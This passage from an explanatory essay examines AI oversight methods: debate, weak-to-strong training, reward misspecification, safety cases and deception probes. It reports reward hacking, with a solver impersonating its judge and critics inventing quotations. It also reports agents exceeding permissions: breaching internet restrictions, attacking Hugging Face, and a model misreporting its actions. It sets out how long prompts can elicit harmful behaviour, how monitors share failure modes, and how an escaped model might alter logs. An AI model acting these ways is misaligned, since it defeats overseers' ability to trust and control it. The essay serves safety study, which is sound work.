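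This guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Bob can calculate the sensitivity from Alice's stated answers without knowing which of them are true, so a developer can enforce this condition on a larger model too. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can work with many fewer than $\rho^d$ human judgements unless it uses some knowledge of how people reach them.

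The theorem treats the human's verdict on the final claim as the truth. If judges get one final claim in 1,000 wrong, an honest Alice would lose about three of 3,000 debates, as many as a dishonest Alice might lose under the theorem's minimum. Running more debates would not distinguish the two, because both would have proportionally more losses. Asking several judges about each claim would help only with mistakes they don't share.

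### Debates in practice

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on human judges who knew little about the subject. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a scientific or technological development, and another defended a false one. Neither had special training for debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements.

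Results with AI judges were mixed. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will make that model more accurate.

Training makes the judge's task harder, because the debaters can learn its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards.) Without an opponent, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the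 judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. More importantly, it stayed near its peak, which is very useful because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

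However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited the number of words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because its reward depended on winning. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

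*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The experiments did not involve training the debaters. Developers can measure the critic's advantage on problems with known answers, but for a larger model working on problems that nobody can solve, they would have to assume that this advantage carries over.

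### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by GPT-2, a much smaller and weaker model. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on a variety of tasks, so it had clearly not just copied GPT-2's answers, but it did worse than when they trained it on the true labels.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved when this should happen for tasks with numerical answers. Let $f$ be the true function, $w$ the weak supervisor, and $s$ the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels. Write $d(g,h)$ for the average squared difference between two functions. Then

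$$d(s,f)\le d(w,f)-d(s,w) .$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the trained model disagrees with it by 0.04, the trained model's error is at most $0.10-0.04=0.06$.

The theorem assumes that the functions the strong model can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in it. The set must contain the true function, a condition called realisability, and training must find the function in the set closest to the supervisor. Convexity holds if the developer keeps the model's activations fixed and trains only a final linear layer, but generally not if training changes the whole network.

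The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem, with $w$, $s$ and $f$ as the corners of a triangle. If the angle at $s$ were less than 90 degrees, a small step from $s$ towards $f$ would lead to a function closer to $w$. That function would also be in the set, because the set is convex, so $s$ would not be the closest function to $w$. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared length of the side from $w$ to $f$ is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which is the inequality above.

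The improvement comes from the part of the supervisor's error that the strong model can't copy. Suppose the supervisor's error of 0.10 has two unrelated parts, 0.06 that the strong model can express with its linear layer and 0.04 that it can't. The strong model copies the first part and leaves out the second. A more flexible model could copy both, so its disagreement with the supervisor would be zero and the bound would be $0.10-0=0.10$. The theorem would still be true, but it would guarantee no improvement. A larger model may be able to copy more of its supervisor's errors, so the gain won't necessarily grow with size.

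Disagreement can also be a bad sign if the true function isn't in the set. Suppose the supervisor is perfect, but the strong model can't express the right answers and misses them by 0.04. The formula would give an error of at most $-0.04$, which is impossible. In this case the disagreement measures the strong model's own mistakes.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result on a standard dataset for predicting a chemical property of molecules, with eight weak supervisors. In all eight cases, the trained model's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. Their second theorem allows for this by adding terms for an imperfect fit and a limited sample. Making the sampling term ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. But choosing the supervisor with the lowest error minus disagreement did identify the best of the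 eight trained models.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theory to other measures of error. In its experiments with language and image data, the disagreement was also consistently larger than the real improvement. The two matched better when the researchers measured errors against the best version of the strong model trained on true labels. Developers can't make this comparison when they have only the weak supervisor's labels.

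The laboratory with the deception probe could use this method on its larger model by having the small model score the larger model's answers for deception, then fitting a linear probe to those scores by squared error. This would satisfy the convexity assumption. But if the small model mistakes a confident tone for honesty, and the larger model's activations encode tone, the new probe can learn the same mistake. The laboratory could measure how often the probe and the small model disagree, but it would need true labels to know which was right.

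### Imperfect rewards and rare behaviour

In training from human feedback, developers often fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best possible result of this training is

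$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reward model scores a bad answer 5 points too high. Training then makes that answer $e^5$, or about 148, times more likely than it should be relative to any correctly scored answer. If the developer halves the penalty, the factor becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A reward error that is minor under a strong penalty can therefore become serious under a weak one, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. To guarantee a good result, a developer would need to bound the reward model's error on every answer the language model might learn to give, including kinds of answers that no one has rated yet.

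The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ in the formula is always positive, so this training never removes an answer completely. Yotam Wolf and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that this leaves models open to attack. They proved, within their theoretical framework, that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and that the probability of success grows with the length of the prompt.

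A simple mixture shows how this can happen. Suppose a model writes as a harmful character with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise as a harmless one. An attacker writes a prompt in which every sentence is ten times more likely to come from the harmful character. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues as the harmful character after $k$ sentences are about

$$10^{-6}\times10^{k} .$$

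After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1. If further training made the harmful character 1,000 times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

The mixture model requires every new sentence in the prompt to add evidence for the harmful character. The argument therefore doesn't cover a language model that becomes more cautious as a prompt gets more suspicious, or an attacker who runs out of space. It also doesn't cover a system in which a separate filter blocks harmful answers, and it shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone can find it. The exception for behaviour with zero probability matters less, because language models normally give every text some positive probability. A laboratory can test the main assumption on a larger model by lengthening an attack and measuring how the probability of a harmful answer changes. If the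 probability levels off at a low value, this attack doesn't work as the mixture model predicts, though another attack might.

### Trading one doubt for another

Proving a theorem about a training method replaces doubt about the method with doubt about the theorem's assumptions. This helps when the assumptions are easier to test than the outcome. For example, a developer who can't judge a long research report can still calculate whether its conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims. But in weak-to-strong training, testing the realisability assumption requires true labels, and the method is used because those labels are missing.

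The accuracy of a debate's judge falls between these extremes. A developer can't check every answer, but can give some of the final claims to a panel of experts and measure how often the judge is wrong. This takes far less work than checking whole answers, because each claim is small. The claims have to come from fully trained debaters, because training may teach them to steer towards the kinds of claims that the judge gets wrong. The developer would also have to repeat the measurement for each larger model, because it may exploit mistakes by the judge that the previous model did not.

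## Deciding whether to scale: safety cases

A developer deciding whether to train or release a larger model usually has test results, a few statistical bounds, and perhaps a theorem whose assumptions nobody has fully checked. A safety case combines this evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers have since adopted them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

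*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains why the use of safety cases spread. Companies in dangerous industries used to follow detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies too little reason to look for dangers in their own systems. Under a safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Most practitioners think this works, but there is little empirical evidence for it, and some critics say that safety cases create false confidence.

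### From claim to challenge

Suppose the laboratory with the deception probe wants its employees to use the larger model for programming. It worries that the model might secretly send confidential data to an outside server. The probe, refitted to the larger model, should flag the deception, and a network barrier should block the transfer.

A safety case starts with a claim about an outcome, such as "at most 1 in 10,000 attempts to send data out would succeed". "We tested the model thoroughly" doesn't qualify because it describes the laboratory's work, not the result. The claim applies only in a stated context, such as a particular version of the model, a particular set of employees and tools, and the next 90 days. In an illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and some further training, and has to write a new case once the model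 exceeds those allowances.

The argument connects the claim to things the laboratory can investigate. If people stop every attempt that the probe flags, then

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})=P(\text{probe misses})\times P(\text{barrier fails}\mid\text{probe misses}).$$

The claim follows if the probe misses at most 1 attempt in 1,000 and the barrier fails in at most a tenth of the attempts the probe misses.

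Different parts of this argument need different kinds of evidence. A statistical bound is the natural choice for the probe, and 3,000 fresh transcripts without a miss would give the required limit at 95% confidence. Engineers could prove that the barrier's filtering program rejects every message to an unapproved address, since the program is small and its job is precisely defined. But the proof would not cover a route that bypasses the program. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recounts that an OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions in September 2026 and queried a public chatbot. So the laboratory also needs tests in which people and models try to get data out by any route they can think of.

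The laboratory then lists its assumptions, which are that the test attempts resemble real ones, the transcripts are labelled correctly, and somebody will respond to each alarm before the data has gone. Finally, a reviewer looks for a way the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. For instance, the model might hide data inside a message to an approved address, which the filtering program would correctly let through.

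Some claims can't be verified by direct observation. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case defines unacceptable risk as a probability of at least $10^{-7}$ a year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To support a limit that low from a track record alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. Their example relies instead on an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm even if it tries. A few weeks of tests can provide evidence for this, but the argument no longer holds when a larger model passes the capability limits.

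### A case that contains a theorem

In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for a more capable system. In their scenario, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The safety case rests on four claims that need different kinds of support.

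| Claim | Main support it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Tests, and some guarantee that training explored enough strategies |
| An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest | A debate theorem, and tests of its assumptions about arguments and human judges |
| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Continued training and measurement during use |
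| The setting can tolerate some errors | An analysis of what the agent's mistakes could cause |

The theorem supports only the second claim. The guarantee on exploration matters because an agent could play badly on purpose, or never discover an argument that would have beaten it. The fourth claim is included because debate theorems of this kind allow errors. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks and answers honestly on 95% of them, 500 of its answers could be false. That error rate may be acceptable when colleagues repeat important experiments, but not if one false answer could cause a catastrophe.

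The sketch is explicitly a list of work to do. It is useful because it shows what the theorem would contribute if its assumptions held, and what would still be missing.

### Arguments written too late

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In their view, an engineer starts a safety case when design begins and keeps revising it until the system is retired. Published AI safety cases mostly try to justify a finished model just before release. The group argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed a flight test.

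They also object to missing arguments. One published framework includes the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and supports it directly with evidence, with no argument linking the two. If the evidence were that the model failed 50 hacking exercises, the safety case would still need an explanation of why such a model couldn't attack a real company. Reviewers can't criticise that explanation if nobody has written it. Feakins and colleagues warn that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

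The success of safety cases in other industries seems to give no reason to trust them in AI if developers don't use those industries' methods. Even if developers did, the methods may help less than they do in aviation, where engineers know a good deal about how metal cracks and engines fail, and so know which dangers to look for at the design stage. Starting a safety case earlier would show an AI developer which training decisions created a risk, but the developer would still lack a theory of how those decisions affect a larger model.

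### OpenAI's rules for proceeding

OpenAI now applies some of these ideas during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

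*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how safety cases are challenged under the procedure. After a team writes its case, another person looks for holes in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to reply. A senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a security flaw or other new problem might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

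These are improvements on leaving the decision to the team that wants to proceed. But all three people with a veto still work for the company that a delay would set back, and thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident when a safeguard stops it. Such attempts show how often a developer depends on each safeguard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the use of the finished model by employees or the public.

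According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment. As access to a model widens, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. It adopted many of these measures after July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it concluded that it shouldn't depend on sandboxes alone.

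OpenAI has also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deciding against release didn't require a theory of deception, because a failure that has already happened can justify stopping. Relying on a passed test needs further justification, since it means predicting how the model will behave in cases nobody has tried.

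Outsiders now check part of the argument. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims depend on each other. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, the absence of known attempts is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

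Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may remove confidential information but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### Thresholds and competitors

A developer also needs to know when a safety case no longer holds. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether developers can monitor their models reliably.

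OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_j$ to the token that actually comes $j$-th in a text of $n$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p_j\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. One reason is that models split text into tokens differently. If two models each give a passage a total probability of $2^{-100}$, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 50, their perplexities are 2 and 4, although they predicted the passage equally well. Developers can correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens. But perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements that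 come from letting a model reason in steps, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

OpenAI did not specify a value for the first threshold or how anyone would enforce it. Even a precise threshold would only determine when a developer has to make a new argument, and people would still have to agree on what evidence is enough.

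Competition can affect a company's decision about whether to scale. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cites the cost of pausing as a reason for common standards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy previously required the company to "develop an affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around risk reports and plans for improving safety. The new version dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

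One developer's pause might not make the world much safer if a less careful company would soon release an equally dangerous model. A company that proceeds for this reason should say that it is accepting a risk. It should not present the decision as the conclusion of a safety case, because a competitor's progress is not evidence that a model is safe.

### What medicine permits

People who think empirical validation is enough often point to medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism isn't fully understood based on staged trials. A small group takes the drug first, usually to find a safe dose, and then a larger group of patients does. In the last stage before approval, researchers typically randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment.

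Drug trials can still miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, the same limit as for the probe. At that rate, ten million users would have 10,000 cases. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after American regulators approved it, when a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

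Some of the conditions that make this system work also hold for AI, but several don't.

| Condition in medicine | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Patients receive the same drug that researchers tested | Yes, if the developer freezes the model; no, for a larger model |
| Doctors can measure the outcome, such as survival | For visible failures, but often not for deception |
| Later patients resemble those in the trial | Partly; users find new tasks, and attackers search for failures |
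| The drug can't recognise a trial | Not reliably |
| Small trials limit the harm | Only while the model stays contained |
| An independent regulator decides | Usually not; developers mostly decide for themselves |

A coding assistant that runs in a sandbox and sometimes writes programs that crash can be tested in much the same way as a drug. A developer can release it to 1,000 users, compare their results with those of a control group, and withdraw it if it does badly. OpenAI similarly widens exposure in steps, from research to employees and then to the public. The comparison with drugs is much weaker for a model that might deceive its testers or break into other companies' systems, because a small trial would not measure the harm well or confine it to the participants.

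Medicine also gives only limited support to scaling. Regulators may approve a drug without knowing how it works, but a chemically similar drug normally needs its own trials. Before extending results from adults to children, regulators want some theoretical justification for thinking that the illness and the drug's effects are similar in both groups. By the same standard, the laboratory may trust a well-tested probe without knowing why it works, but it needs new tests or a good argument before trusting the probe on a larger model.

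### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually answer doubts about one safeguard by adding others, which helps much less if the safeguards miss the same cases. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one problem defeats several safeguards at once. In a simple model of two detectors, a fraction $\beta$ of each one's misses comes from causes that defeat both, and the other misses are independent. If each detector misses a fraction $p$ of deceptive answers, then

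$$P(\text{both miss})\approx\beta p+\bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2 .$$

With $p=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is $0.0001+0.00000081$, or about 1 in 10,000, compared with one in a million if all the misses were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third detector with the same weakness would hardly help. Even if only one miss in 1,000 had a shared cause, both detectors would miss about two answers in a million, twice the rate for independent misses.

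Two probes trained on the same transcripts share any mistakes in the labels. A probe and a model that reads the transcript may both miss an unfamiliar kind of deception, but a network barrier doesn't depend on recognising deception at all. Adding a barrier to a probe is therefore better than adding a second probe, even if the barrier fails more often. The failure of one safeguard can also cause another to fail. A model that escapes from its sandbox might alter the records that monitors depend on, which is one reason OpenAI advises keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

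The laboratory can't estimate $\beta$ from a test in which neither detector misses anything, because there are no misses to compare. It could run both detectors on deliberately difficult transcripts. If each misses 100 and 10 of those are the same, the overlap is a tenth, though it might be different for ordinary transcripts. It could also test the pair directly. To show at 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 deceptive transcripts gets past both detectors, it would need about 30,000 suitable ones, and at least one detector would have to catch each.

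### Three uses for the probe

The evidence the laboratory needs depends on what happens when the probe is wrong. Suppose the laboratory first uses the probe to log suspicious answers for researchers to read. The larger model gives a million answers a day, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 90% of the deceptive answers but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive, but that is still about 90 times the rate in a random sample, so the log would save the researchers a great deal of work.

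For this use, the laboratory needs to refit the probe to the larger model and show on a few hundred labelled transcripts that deceptive answers usually score higher than honest ones. It should also compare the result with that of a probe trained on a copy of the model with random weights. Researchers should read some unflagged answers too, or they will learn only about the kinds of deception that the probe already recognises. The laboratory could start immediately without a proof, as long as nobody treats an empty log as evidence that the model is honest.

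Using the probe as one safeguard among several requires much more evidence. In the case about confidential data, the laboratory needs at least 3,000 deceptive transcripts from the larger model that represent the intended use, including long prompts and attacks by people who know how the probe works. It also has to measure how well the barrier performs on attempts that the probe misses. False alarms matter more because somebody has to act on each one. If staff can review 100 alarms a day, the probe can flag at most about 1 in 10,000 of the million answers. Confirming a false-alarm rate that low takes about 30,000 honest transcripts without an alarm.

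The laboratory must repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, and it shouldn't train the model to get low scores from the probe. It needs an argument for why the safeguards would rarely fail together, but not a theorem about deception. It shouldn't yet give the probe this role, because the evidence so far is only a perfect score on a smaller model.

Now suppose the laboratory's only condition for releasing the larger model is that the probe finds no deception in it. The probe would then have to distinguish deceptive models from honest ones, so each deceptive model counts as a single trial. If a model's deception takes a form that the probe can't detect, the probe will miss all of its deceptive answers. The laboratory would have to build 59 deceptive models and catch every one to show with 95% confidence that the probe misses fewer than 1 in 20. Showing that it misses fewer than 1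 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 models. Nobody can train that many frontier models for a test, and models made deceptive on purpose may differ from one that became deceptive by accident.

To replace most of those trials, the laboratory would need a theory showing that deception in any model of the relevant kind must leave a trace the probe can detect. No such theory exists, so the laboratory should not use the probe as the sole condition for release. But if the probe flags some of the larger model's answers and researchers confirm that some of those are deceptive, the laboratory has a good reason to delay the release, even if it does not know how many other deceptive answers the probe missed.
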